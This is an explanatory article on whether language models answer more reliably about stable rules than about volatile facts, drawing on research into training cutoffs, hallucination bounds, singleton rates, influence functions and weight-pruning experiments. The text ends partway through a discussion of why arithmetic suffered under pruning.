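# Are language models more reliable on lasting rules than on changing facts?

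## What are stable rules and volatile particulars?

Language models, the computer programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write text by repeatedly predicting the next word. Users often hear that these models' answers are reliable on general knowledge, such as how a method works, but unreliable on names, dates, figures and current office-holders. A *rule* is general knowledge that covers many cases, such as a method, mechanism, law or procedure. A *particular* is a fact about one named thing, such as a birthday, a price or the head of a company. Either can be *stable* (unlikely to change within a few years) or *volatile* (likely to change in that time).

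Plenty of ordinary questions need a rule and a particular at once. Suppose that in the first week of December 2026 someone asks a chatbot for the monthly payment on a $300,000 home loan over 30 years, at the current average US rate. The method is a standard formula:

payment = P × r × (1 + r)^N / ((1 + r)^N − 1)

Here P is the amount borrowed, r is the monthly interest rate (the yearly rate divided by 12) and N is the number of monthly payments. Each month, interest adds to the debt and the payment reduces it. The formula gives the monthly payment that brings the debt to zero after N months. The formula will be the same next year, but the rate will probably change. According to The Vindicator's *Mortgage rate holds steady at 7.21%* (2026), the mortgage buyer Freddie Mac put the 30-year average at 7.21% on December 3, up from 6.19% a year earlier. At 7.21%, the monthly payment is $2,038.

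The answer can be wrong if either the formula or the rate is wrong, even when the other is right. The right formula with last year's rate gives $1,835 a month, which is $203 too low. The right rate gives $2,636 if interest is wrongly charged on the full $300,000 for all 30 years, as if the borrower never paid any of it back. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau describes the problem with rates in *Your mortgage calculator may be setting you up for a surprise*. Ordinary calculators use a standard formula, but the result is accurate only if the user enters the right rate.

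### Where a model's answers come from

A model gets most of its knowledge from *pretraining*, which OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) describes as predicting the next word in huge amounts of text. The training software compares the model's prediction with the word that follows, then adjusts the model's *weights*, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make that word a little more probable. The text doesn't label sentences as true or false. The trained model completes "The capital of Germany is" with "Berlin" because training has made that word very probable there. It has no table of facts that somebody could open and correct.

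Developers also shuffle the training text, as Fierro, Garneau and colleagues (2024) point out in *MULAN*, a study of how models treat changeable facts. A model can therefore see a sentence placing the goalkeeper Gianluigi Buffon at Paris Saint-Germain before or after one placing him at Juventus, and the order doesn't indicate which is more recent.

A model's training text contains little or nothing written after a certain date, called the *training cutoff*. Developers seldom move this date forward in a finished model, partly because training on new material can damage the model's existing abilities. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives January 2026 as the cutoff for its model Claude Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* page, the model came out on June 9, 2026, about five months after that cutoff. Mortgage rates had been climbing since late February,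 so the model's training text included none of that rise.

A single cutoff date makes the boundary of a model's knowledge look sharper than it is. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) tested a range of models on 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025 and looked for the dates at which scores dropped. They found two drops for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, which averaged 1.25 on a scale from 0 to 2 for events up to February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 afterwards. Anthropic's declared cutoff of January 2025 matches the second drop but not the first. Asking a model for its cutoff doesn't solve the problem either. OpenAI declared a cutoff of July 2024 for GPT-OSS-120B, the test indicated September 2023, and the model's own answer was September 2021.

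Old text can also outnumber new text in a model's training data. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) collected monthly versions of about 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles and checked which month's version each model predicted best. The RedPajama models predicted the 2019 versions best, although their training text included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023. Later web crawls still contain many old copies of the same pages, and deduplication software misses copies that differ slightly. So a model may have a different *effective* cutoff for each source. Cheng and colleagues give the example of someone who takes tax advice from a model whose advertised cutoff is 2023 but whose version of the tax code dates from 2022.

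A model may also have information from after its stated cutoff. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that the stated date may cover only pretraining, while user feedback that the developer gathers later adds small amounts of newer information. The release date is the safe upper limit for the true cutoff, unless the developer keeps updating the standing instructions that accompany each conversation.

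All of this concerns *answering from memory*, which means using only what training stored in the model's weights, with no document or search result in the input. Many chatbots can also answer from a document, such as a pasted page or a search result, which the software adds to the model's input without changing the weights. A model with Thursday's mortgage report in its input can give Thursday's rate whatever its training cutoff, provided it reads the report correctly. A model's error rate from memory is therefore a poor guide to its error rate with a search tool, and vice versa.

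### Four properties in one claim

The popular contrast between lasting rules and changing facts runs together at least four properties, and they come apart in ordinary cases.

The first difference between stable rules and volatile particulars is how fast the truth changes. Piryani, Mert and Jatowt (2026), in *How often do Answers Change?*, sort questions into twelve classes by how soon they expect the answer to change, from within an hour to never. "Volatile" covers the first ten classes, up to a few years, and "stable" covers the last two. The rate of change can also vary for a single question. For example, the leader of the Olympic medal table can change from hour to hour during the Games but not between them. Of the 4,031 questions in their collection, 1,121 had a rate of change that depended on circumstances in this way.

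Many tests use coarser labels. FreshQA, a widely used set of 600 questions, has three (never-changing, slow-changing and fast-changing), according to *Judging Against the Reference* (2026). *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?* (Pletenev, Marina and colleagues, 2025) uses two, "evergreen" and "mutable", which puts a head of state and a share price in the same class. Fierro and colleagues warn that a changing fact can look, in text, like a fixed fact with several right answers. Sentences that name the different clubs Buffon played for, each true at a different time, look like sentences that name the different neighbours of France, which are all true at once.

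Facts also differ in whether they can be worked out. The solution of 3x + 5 = 20 follows from the rules of algebra, so a model can solve it even if it hasn't seen that equation before. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) separates "systematic" facts of this sort, such as arithmetic, from "arbitrary" facts, whose truth can't be determined from the training text. This distinction is different from the one between rules and particulars. The weekday of July 4, 1976 is a particular that can be worked out from the calendar, while a legal speed limit is a rule that can't be deduced, because a legislature chose the number. Models can also get an answer wrong when it can in principle be worked out. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3, when asked ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", answered 2 or 3 instead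 of 1.

Facts also differ in how often people write them down. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. His birthday is as stable as George Washington's and no harder to deduce, but a great many pages repeat Washington's, while Kalai's is a *rare fact*, one that appears once or a few times in the training text. Frequent repetition doesn't guarantee a current answer, however. Newspapers print the average mortgage rate every week, so the training text contains a great many values for it, nearly all out of date.

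The last property is whether the fact has changed since the model's cutoff. Volatility is only a forecast of such a change. Whether the change has happened depends on which model is asked and when, as much as on the fact. The name of a football team's coach is a volatile particular, but a model can still get it right from memory if the coach has kept the job since the cutoff. Facts that seem settled can also change. Pletenev and colleagues checked older question sets and found that the answer key of a 2020 set gave Nigeria as the largest economy in Africa, but by 2025 it was South Africa. They also found that the number of teams in the Greek Super League had gone from 18 to 14.

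Crossing rules and particulars with speed of change gives four cells:

| | Stable | Volatile |
|---|---|---|
| **Rule** | How to solve a linear equation | A clinical guideline; the steps for a task in a software interface |
| **Particular** | The birthday of a minor scholar | The coach of a football club |

The popular claim is about the top left and bottom right cells. People tend to forget the volatile rule, perhaps because "rule" suggests permanence. Pęzik and colleagues came across one while testing Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. They asked it, indirectly, whether factory workers with 15 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood needed any intervention. The model relied on older, laxer US workplace standards and expressed no doubt that they were current. The European Union had made 15 micrograms its limit in February 2024, and the model's measured cutoff was October 2023. That error could matter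 more to a worker's doctor than a wrong birthday, and the doctor could not have detected it from the wording of the answer.

### Wrong, out of date, or no answer

A *hallucination* is a plausible false statement presented as fact, like the three birthdays. A *stale answer* was once true but no longer is, like 6.19% for this week's mortgage rate. Kalai and colleagues define hallucination broadly as plausible falsehood, which includes a stale answer given as current. They also note a common narrower definition, output with no grounding in the training text or the user's prompt, which excludes stale answers because the training text did contain them. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Newer text corrects a stale answer, but it doesn't help with a birthday that it also leaves out.

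*Abstention* means declining to answer, or saying that one does not know. How often a model abstains affects how its score should be interpreted. OpenAI compared two of its 2025 models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The model o4-mini got 24% right, got 75% wrong and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right, got 26% wrong and abstained on 52%. Across all questions, o4-mini was slightly more accurate, but only about 24% of the answers it gave were right, compared with about 46% for gpt-5-thinking-mini. A user deciding whether to believe an answer needs to know how often the answers a model gives are right. Kalai and colleagues argue that scoreboards which count only right answers encourage developers to build models that guess.

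Instead of answering flatly or refusing, a model can state how confident it is in an answer. Researchers judge this stated confidence by its calibration and by how well it separates right answers from wrong ones. *Calibration* is agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are correct. If a model gives 100 answers with 80% confidence and 80 are right, it is well calibrated at that level; if 60 are right, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points. Good calibration can still be useless for choosing between answers. A model that is right half the time and gives every answer 50% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its user can't tell which answers are right.

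*AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. When the score is confidence, the positive cases are usually the correct answers, so AUROC measures how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones. Suppose a model gives three correct answers with confidences of 90%, 80% and 60%, and two wrong ones with 70% and 30%. The correct answer has the higher confidence in five of the six possible pairs of a correct and a wrong answer (the exception is 60% against 70%), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Perfect sorting scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. A model that always gives 50% confidence also scores 0.5, because ties count as half. Halving every confidence in the example would worsen the calibration but not change the AUROC.

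### Two versions of the claim

The same measure that tests a confidence can also test a label, such as "stable rule" or "volatile particular." In the strong form of the popular claim, knowing only which label fits an answer is enough to tell whether to trust it. In the weak form, the label is one useful signal among several, along with how obscure the subject is, how old the model is and whether it was given a document to work from.

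A result from Pletenev and colleagues bears on part of the strong form. They tried to separate right from wrong answers by a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on six standard question sets, using only the estimated probability that each question was evergreen. The AUROC was between 0.47 and 0.52 on every set, about what guessing would give. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the answer keys are years old, and an outdated answer that matched an outdated key would have counted as correct. The test also did not distinguish rules from particulars.

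A fairer test uses the two cells of the table that the popular claim ignores, which are rules that change, such as clinical guidelines, and particulars that stay fixed, such as scholars' birthdays. If being a rule makes an answer reliable, models should do well on the guidelines and badly on the birthdays. If stability makes it reliable, they should do the reverse. If reliability instead depends on how rare a fact is and whether the answer can be worked out, neither label will predict it well by itself, and models should be reliable on famous scholars' birthdays but not on obscure scholars' birthdays.

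## Why should isolated facts be harder to learn than patterns?

Kalai and Vempala distinguish systematic facts, such as arithmetic, from arbitrary ones, such as birthdays, as part of a mathematical argument about hallucination. They proved that, under certain conditions, a model must produce a minimum share of false statements about arbitrary facts, which depends on how many such facts appear only once in the training text. They see "no statistical reason" why a model should hallucinate about systematic facts.

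One of their examples is a sentence saying that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. People write many sentences like this, so a program that predicts text well should assign a reasonable probability to both "sandwich" and "salad" after "tuna". When the program generates text, it will produce such sentences about as often as people do, and nearly all of them will be false, even if every sentence in the training text is true.

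Kalai and colleagues later extended the argument to models that answer questions and can reply "I don't know". They start from a link between giving answers and checking them.

### From checking answers to giving them

A model that generates answers can also be used to classify them as valid or not, because it assigns a probability to every possible answer. Answers with a probability above a chosen threshold count as valid, and the rest count as errors.

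Ignoring leap years, each person has one correct birthday and 364 wrong ones. Kalai and colleagues imagine a test in which half the items are true statements, drawn as often as they occur in the training text, and half are wrong dates picked at random. Their checker accepts any date to which the model gives a probability above one divided by the number of wrong answers, which here is 1/364, or about 0.27%.

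The checker accepts a wrong date only if the model generates it more than 1/364 of the time. For a given person, the 364 wrong dates share half the test items equally, so each accounts for 1/728 of the test. The model therefore makes this error at least twice as often when generating as when checking.

The checker may also reject a true statement because the model gives it too little probability. Suppose it rejects 30% of the true statements, for an error rate of 15% on the whole test. If the model is calibrated, about 30% of its own output also falls below the threshold. Very little of that output can be true, because each valid answer below the threshold has at most a 1/364 chance of being generated. Nearly all of the 30% is therefore wrong, which is again about twice the checking error.

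Adding the two cases gives the paper's Theorem 1:

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − max|V| / min|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's responses that are wrong, and err_iiv is the share of the "is it valid?" test that the model gets wrong. |V| is the number of valid responses to a question and |E| is the number of wrong ones. The theorem uses the largest |V| and the smallest |E| across all questions. A birthday question has two valid responses (the right date and "I don't know") and 364 wrong ones, so the term |V|/|E| is only 0.55%. A true-or-false question has only one wrong answer, so the term is at least 1 and the bound is useless. Kalai and colleagues cover multiple-choice questions with a separate theorem.

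The last term, δ, measures miscalibration in a narrower sense than the usual comparison of stated confidence with accuracy. It is the difference between the shares of the training distribution and of the model's output that lie above the threshold. If a model misjudges 10% of the test items and δ is 1%, at least 18% of its birthday responses must be wrong.

Kalai and colleagues give two reasons to expect δ to be small. First, if a model put too much total probability on the answers above the threshold, scaling all of those probabilities down by the same factor would improve its predictions, so training should already have made that correction. Second, OpenAI's measurements showed that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining, though less so after reinforcement learning (later training that rewards preferred responses). The GPT-4 result is only indirect support,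 because picking among four options is a different task from generating a date.

### Counting what appears only once

If the training text gives a person's birthday, a model can memorise it and check it perfectly. If it doesn't, the model has no information about the date, just as if the birthday were drawn at random after training. If the model accepts 100 of the 365 dates for such a person, it has a 265/365 chance of rejecting the right date, and on average it accepts 100/365 of the wrong ones. Right and wrong dates each make up half the test, so the average error is exactly one half, and the same is true for any other number of accepted dates. Theorem 1 doubles this error, so the people whose birthdays are missing from the text count in full towards the minimum error.

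Alan Turing found a way to estimate how often such people come up without a list of them, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953. Suppose a training text has N birthday statements, all drawn independently from the same source, and one more is drawn the same way. If all N + 1 statements are shuffled together, the extra one is equally likely to be any of them, and it concerns somebody new exactly when its subject appears only once in the whole pile. So the chance that it concerns somebody new equals the expected share of statements whose subject appears only once. For large N, removing one statement from the pile hardly changes this share.

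Suppose a text has ten birthday statements: five about George Washington, two about Albert Einstein and one about each of three private citizens. Three of the ten are singletons, meaning their subjects appear only once, so the estimated chance that the next statement is about someone new is 30%. This estimate is crude with ten statements but becomes precise with millions.

The *singleton rate*, sr, is the number of facts that appear exactly once divided by the number of training statements of that kind, leaving out any "I don't know". Combining Turing's estimate with Theorem 1 gives a bound that holds with at least 99% probability:

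err ≥ sr − 2 / min|E| − (35 + 6 ln N) / √N − δ

Kalai and colleagues give the example of a training text in which 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once. Suppose the text contains 100 million birthday statements, and 20 million of them are the only mention of that person's birthday. The second term subtracts 0.55 percentage points from the 20% and the third about 1.5, so a perfectly calibrated model must get at least 18% of its birthday responses wrong. With only a million statements, the third term grows to almost 12 points, and the guaranteed minimum error rate drops below 8%.

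A simple program comes close to this minimum. It memorises every birthday in the text and picks a random date for everybody else, replying "I don't know" as often as that reply appears in the training text. Kalai and colleagues prove that this program is calibrated, and with 100 million statements its error rate is at most about 20.1%. So for a calibrated model with plenty of data, the singleton rate is a good estimate of the lowest achievable error rate.

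The names of capital cities are just as arbitrary, since no rule makes Canberra the capital of Australia. But there are only about 200, and they recur constantly in any large collection of text. Their singleton rate is practically zero, and so is the minimum error. Kalai and colleagues make the same point about Einstein's birthday, which large models rarely get wrong.

The 20% refers to errors about people whose birthdays the training text never gives. The memorising program gets the singletons right, and they serve only to show how often those other people come up. The 20% is also an average over questions that ask about each person as often as the training text mentions them, so famous people count heavily. Somebody who asks only about obscure people should expect far more errors.

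The rate also differs between kinds of facts, and Kalai and Vempala prove a separate bound for each. In their hypothetical example, if half of all posts about people's lunches appeared only once, about half of a calibrated model's lunch reports would be false. The model should be much more accurate about titles of academic papers. Authors want readers, so even a paper that nobody cites tends to appear on a CV, an institutional page and several indexes. Yet invented references are among the best-known hallucinations. The singleton rate can't explain them, and Kalai and Vempala suggest limited model capacity as one possible cause.

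### Spelling, counting letters and birthdays

Kalai and colleagues use spelling, letter counting and birthdays to show when the "is it valid?" test is easy or hard. They draw each as a scatter of valid and invalid examples that a classifier has to separate. A simple boundary is enough for spelling, because the training text is full of correctly spelled words and a model readily learns to reject "Greatings. How kan eye help?" For birthdays, valid and invalid examples are mixed with no pattern, so no boundary can separate them.

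Letter counting lies in between. The examples follow a perfectly regular pattern, but the classifier can't represent it, just as straight lines can't form a circle. DeepSeek-V3, the model that miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", receives the word as chunks called *tokens*, something like D, EEP, SEE and K, rather than as eight letters. DeepSeek-R1, from the same company, writes out its reasoning before answering. It spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one D. Kalai and colleagues assume that the two models had similar training data, so they attribute the difference to the models themselves.

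A model can fail on even a simple pattern if it cannot represent that pattern. Trigram models, dominant in the 1980s and 1990s, predict each word from only the two words before it. Suppose such a model has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" with either "her mind" or "his mind". Both openings end in "out of", so the model treats them identically and must be wrong at least half the time, even though the pronoun rule is simple and the training text may illustrate it a million times. More text would not help this model, but using more of the preceding words would.

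Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for errors on systematic facts, meaning that the data contain enough information to learn the rule. A given model may still be unable to represent or apply it. Kalai and colleagues list other causes of error. Some problems follow known rules but would take any computer impossibly long to solve, such as breaking a strong code. An unusual question can also resemble a familiar one. For example, some models may go wrong when asked whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier, because the wording is rare in their training text. And a model can pick up a common misconception from text that repeats it. On this account, rules have an advantage over isolated facts because a model can learn them from examples, but a given model may not have done so.

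### How far the theorem reaches

The minimum error rate applies to calibrated pretrained models, but the chatbots people use have been trained further. Kalai and colleagues describe a trivial program that never hallucinates. It answers a fixed set of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator and replies "I don't know" to everything else. The theorem does not apply to this program because it is badly calibrated to ordinary text. In their summary for OpenAI, Kalai and colleagues reject the idea that hallucinations are inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain.

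Unless later training supplies the missing birthday, though, the model can only replace a wrong answer with no answer. For a finished chatbot, the singleton rate is therefore better read as a rough minimum for the combined rate of wrong answers and abstentions. The split between them depends on the later training, including whether its scoring rules reward guesses.

The theorem also doesn't cover change. Kalai and Vempala assume a static world, and they list outdated training data as a separate cause of hallucination. A prime minister's name appears so often in the training text that its singleton rate is close to zero, so the theorem sets no minimum error for it, even if the prime minister resigns after the training cutoff. Turing's estimate doesn't account for a resignation, because it requires the next statement to come from the same source as all the earlier ones. The theory therefore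 can't confirm that models are unreliable on changing facts, but it does count against the idea that they are reliable on unchanging ones, since the minimum error is high for obscure birthdays.

Two assumptions make the numbers less certain than the argument. The theorem treats every possible answer as equally likely before anyone looks it up. That suits birthdays, but many real facts are partly guessable. Kalai and Vempala mention people who eat the same lunch in the same place every day, whose habits a model could learn. The 20% is also an illustration, not a count of birthdays in a real training set. There are reasons to think singletons are common: developers delete duplicate pages, the web is full of things like meeting notes that nobody repeats, and in many kinds of data a constant share of items appears only once however large the collection grows.

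### Facts that the model has already seen

Invented references suggest that models also fail on facts that appeared, perhaps repeatedly, in their training text. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, explain how this could happen. They assume that training is ideal, that the data contain no errors, and that the model sees every true fact and may treat everything else as false. The only remaining obstacle is the model's limited memory.

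Guo and Li prove that, under the usual penalty for wrong probabilities, a model with too little memory does best by giving every true fact the same high confidence, most false statements zero confidence, and a small share q of false statements exactly the same confidence as the true facts. It therefore treats some false statements as true instead of forgetting some facts or becoming unsure about all of them. When true facts are a tiny fraction of the plausible statements, the memory required is log₂(1/q) bits per fact.

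For instance, suppose that 10,000 of the ten trillion possible 13-digit numbers are genuine product codes. With 10 bits of memory per code, the model would accept about one in 1,024 of the false codes, or nearly ten billion. Each extra bit per code halves that total. No confidence threshold can remove these errors, because one strict enough to reject the false codes would also reject the genuine ones.

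Guo and Li tested this by training small networks, with about 9,000 to 33,000 adjustable weights, to recognise 15,145 random strings of 15 letters. The networks gave most false strings a confidence score near zero, but scored some as high as the true strings. When Guo and Li increased the penalty for forgetting, the networks recognised more true strings and accepted more false ones. In the network with about one weight per string, the scores for true and false strings differed by about 12% more than the theoretical minimum for the errors it made.

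They then further trained Qwen3.5-2B, a small pretrained language model, on either 10,000 made-up 13-digit numbers or 10,000 real ISBNs, the codes that identify books. The model came within 14–22% of the minimum on both. ISBNs contain some regularities, such as publishers' prefixes, but these gave no measurable advantage when the false ISBNs also had realistic prefixes. Both experiments explicitly trained the model to tell true strings from false ones, which ordinary pretraining doesn't do, so they are better evidence for the mathematics than for what happens in a large chatbot.

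Guo and Li come closest to explaining why patterns are easier to learn than isolated facts. They argue that memory runs short even in models with billions of weights, because language, reasoning and isolated facts compete for the same weights. A grammatical rule improves predictions in a vast number of sentences, while a private citizen's birthday improves them in one or two. Training optimizes average predictive success, so the model stores the rule first and the birthday in whatever room is left. Guo and Li didn't test this competition, but it would also explain why a fact needs more than a single mention to be retained reliably.

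### True statements outside the training text

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* left open whether a model could avoid false statements by giving up calibration. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that this works only if the model also stops saying anything new. They define a model's innovation rate as the probability it gives to statements outside its training text. In Kalai and Vempala's setting, a model that innovates will very probably hallucinate, whether or not it is calibrated. Das and Srivastava also prove a bound on hallucination that does not shrink as the training text grows. The original bound did shrink under its weaker assumptions, which left some hope that a large enough text would solve the problem.

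However, their result depends heavily on the setting. It assumes that all statements outside the training text are equally likely to be true, and that a statement is true only if the source of the text could have produced it. For a model trained on Wikipedia, a correct statement that Wikipedia doesn't contain would count as a hallucination. These assumptions make sense for birthdays but not for arithmetic, where a model that has learned the rules can produce any number of new statements, all of them correct.

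*Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) examines a related trade-off in a different mathematical framework, where a program must produce valid sentences and cover as much of a language as possible. The paper constructs collections of languages for which the program's error rate can't fall below a certain level, however narrow its output, and allowing more errors doesn't widen its coverage. These examples are specially built, and we can't tell from them which real facts behave this way.

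In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) argue that scientific discoveries fall between systematic facts, like arithmetic, and arbitrary ones, like birthdays. For example, the known data make some new chemical compounds more plausible than others without settling which exist. They call these plausible but unsettled candidates the frontier. If each candidate has a 20% chance of being true, a model that proposes them would make an average of four false proposals for every discovery. At 50%, it would make one.

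The main experiment used two models, gpt-oss-20b and gemma-3-12b-it, trained to propose a material's formula from its elements, desired properties and crystal structure. Each training set had 10,000 examples, but the share of singletons, examples whose combination of elements appeared only once, varied from 0% to 100% in steps of 10%. The test used formulas added to a public database after the training data was collected. Both models proposed more correct new formulas when trained on more singletons. This remained true for gpt-oss-20b when every training set contained the same 5,000 combinations of elements, so greater variety in the training data doesn't explain the effect.

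Uzunoglu and colleagues also examined errors, testing gpt-oss-20b on unseen materials from the same period as its training data. Discoveries and hallucinations both increased with the share of singletons, as the theory predicts. They report that in earlier simulations by Miao and Kearns, the novelty of the training data drove hallucination in the way Kalai and Vempala had proposed.

When gpt-oss-20b went over the same second-stage training examples three or five times, its calibration worsened as the share of singletons rose, and extra singletons no longer brought more discoveries. Because Uzunoglu and colleagues set the share of singletons themselves, their experiments are good evidence that it affects what a model produces. The experiments can't show how high the share is in ordinary training text, and what appears "once" in them is a combination of elements, a broader category than a single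 fact such as a birthday.

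## Do models handle rules and facts by different means inside?

Guo and Li suggested that rules and isolated facts compete for the same weights, but they did not test this. The singleton-rate theorem doesn't answer the question either, because it concerns what the training text contains, not how a model stores it. Other researchers have examined models more directly, by tracing answers to training documents and by damaging a model's weights to see which abilities get worse.

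### Tracing answers to documents

The surest way to find out whether an answer depends on a document would be to delete the document, train the model again and compare the answers. That would take a full training run for every document. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, instead used *influence functions*, a technique from statistics that estimates the effect without retraining. For a document x, the estimate is:

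influence(x) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ)

Here θ is the model's weights, f is the log-probability the model gives its answer, and L is the *loss*, the penalty for predicting the document badly. The gradient ∇ measures how a quantity changes as each weight changes. Training on the document moves the weights in the direction −∇L, which lowers its loss. H describes how the loss over the whole training text curves around the current weights. Multiplying by the inverse of H makes the move large in directions that barely affect other predictions and small in directions that would make them worse. Multiplying by ∇f converts the move into a change in the answer's log-probability. A positive score means that the document made the answer more probable.

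H has an entry for every pair of weights, far too many to compute for a large model, so Ruis and colleagues approximated it. They considered only the *feed-forward layers*, which process the signal at each word separately, and ignored the *attention layers*, which move information between words. They then divided each score by the amount of information in the answer, to compare a short fact with a long worked solution.

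The researchers studied two versions of Cohere's Command R, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, or weights, both trained on the same text. They sampled 5 million documents from that text, about 2.5 billion tokens, and scored each document against 80 questions per model. Forty questions were factual, such as the height of the tallest mountain or the year the Beinecke Library opened. The other forty needed simple mathematics. The smaller model did two-step arithmetic, such as (7 − 4) × 7, the larger one solved linear equations, and both calculated the slope of a line through two points.

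Ruis and colleagues found that a document that helped with one slope problem tended to help with other slope problems with different numbers. They found this pattern in three of the four combinations of model and task, most strongly for the larger model's slope problems. For most factual questions, a document's usefulness for one question did not correlate with its usefulness for another. Similar wording doesn't seem to explain the result, because the correlation mostly disappeared when they repeated the experiment with questions that looked like the mathematical ones but needed no reasoning. However, they attribute some of the correlation to the way the solutions set out their steps.

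Ruis and colleagues then searched for the answer to each question in its 500 most influential documents, the top 0.01% of the sample. They found it for 55% of factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one, which was asked more obscure questions. For mathematical questions the figures were 7.4% and zero, even counting cases where the steps were spread across separate documents. Yet for 13 of the 20 two-step sums, they found at least one step worked out elsewhere in the sample.

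The influential documents for mathematics often showed the method instead. Code or equations for calculating a slope appeared in the top 100 documents for 16 of the 20 slope problems with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger one. One was a JavaScript function for finding the equation of a line. Models also benefit from reading methods alongside the question. In *Procedural Knowledge at Scale Improves Reasoning* (2026), solution plans and ways of checking the work generally helped more than definitions, formulas and theorems.

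Individual documents also had less influence, per unit of information in the answer, on mathematical answers than on factual ones. The amount of influence varied more across factual questions, which makes sense if a fact depends on a few specific documents that a random sample may or may not include. Unexpectedly, with the larger model, the top documents accounted for a bigger share of the total positive influence on mathematical answers than on factual ones. This may be noise. Ruis and colleagues also suggest that a model has to see a fact many times to memorise it, which would spread the influence over more documents.

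The sample is a small part of the training text, so the models might have learned their mathematics from rare documents that it missed. Ruis and colleagues think this unlikely for such basic arithmetic, especially as the top documents were so relevant. The choice of questions is a more serious limit, because they picked kinds of mathematics that the models already got right at least 80% of the time, while each model got half of the factual questions wrong. The experiment therefore compares a skill the models had mastered with facts they only partly knew. It also did not test rules that nobody can work out by reasoning, such as a speed limit or a filing deadline, which a model may well have to memorise as it would a birthday.

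### How far to trust the tracing

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested whether influence functions identify the training documents a model learned something from. They trained small GPT-2-style models with and without the sentences that carried a piece of knowledge, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland. When only the model trained on the full text had learned it, they checked whether those sentences were ranked as the most influential.

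In a model trained on a general collection of text, at most 35% of the ten most influential sentences for a fact mentioned both halves of it. In a model trained on Wikipedia, at most 26% did. Many of the others mentioned only one half, such as Warsaw without Poland. The results for grammar ranged from 30% for words like "himself" to 86% for sentences of the form "there are few cars".

A high score is therefore weak evidence that a document taught the model a fact. This is less of a problem for Ruis and colleagues' main comparison, because they confirmed by hand that the documents contained the answers. If their method missed documents that state facts, the 55% and 30% figures are probably too low. But it might also have missed worked answers to the mathematical questions, and the models in the check were far smaller than Command R.

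Before retraining, Sindlinger and colleagues removed every sentence that mentioned both halves of a fact, along with many that mentioned only one. Accuracy on the facts that Wikipedia supported fell surprisingly little, from 20.5% to 17.3%. The test offered a fixed list of candidate answers, so a model could sometimes use related facts or general tendencies to choose correctly, even without the sentences that stated the fact.

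### Removing rarely used weights

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) damaged a model to find out whether it uses different parts of its weights to recite memorised text than it uses for everything else.

The method relies on *loss curvature*, which measures how sharply the loss rises as the weights change. The loss is like the height of a landscape in which each position is a setting of the weights. A trained model sits near the bottom of a valley. In some directions the ground rises steeply, so a small change to the weights makes the predictions much worse, while in others it stays nearly flat.

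For a single memorised passage, some directions are very steep, because a small change is enough to spoil the recitation. But averaged over many texts, the directions that many inputs share are steep, and those that serve only a few inputs are nearly flat. Suppose one direction has a curvature of 100 for a single memorised passage and zero for 999 other texts. Its average is 0.1. A direction that helps with grammar might have a curvature of only 2, but for all 1,000 texts, so its average is 2.

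To estimate the average for a block of weights, Merullo and colleagues ran about 20 million tokens through the model and recorded two things: the signals a entering the block, and the gradients g of the loss at its output. The approximation is:

F ≈ E[ggᵀ] ⊗ E[aaᵀ]

F is the estimated curvature, E is an average over the text, and ⊗ combines every output pattern with every input pattern. Each combination is one direction, and its curvature is the output pattern's strength multiplied by the input pattern's. Merullo and colleagues ranked the directions from highest to lowest curvature, kept the top ones until they made up 60% of the total, and set the rest to zero. They did this in three feed-forward layers of OLMo-2 7B, an open model, and compared the edited model's scores with the original's.

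| Task | Share of original performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with a source supplied | 93–99% |
| Facts from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

The question set TriviaQA gives the cleanest comparison between remembering a fact and reading it. After the edit, the model's score from memory fell from 78% to 65%, while its score when given the relevant Wikipedia page fell only from 76% to 72%. The edit harmed what the model had stored much more than its ability to find an answer on a page.

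Accuracy on facts about common relations, such as a country and its largest city, changed by only a few points, while accuracy on the rarest, such as a company and its chief executive, fell by as much as 78%. The ranking by rarity is rough, because Merullo and colleagues took it from an earlier model with different training text. Chief executives also change, so the training text may name several for the same company. The experiment can't separate the effect of this turnover from that of rarity, and it doesn't test whether a model holds any internal sign that a company has since replaced its chief executive.

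### Why did arithmetic suffer?

The edit reduced mathematical ability more than factual recall, though logic survived, so it did not separate rules from particulars. Performance clearly fell on a set of two-digit sums and longer calculations. Accuracy dropped from 29% to 12% on multi-step arithmetic and from 62% to 40% on a test that involves counting objects. On a harder exam, the mathematics score fell from 23% to 16%, while the computer science score stayed at 26%.

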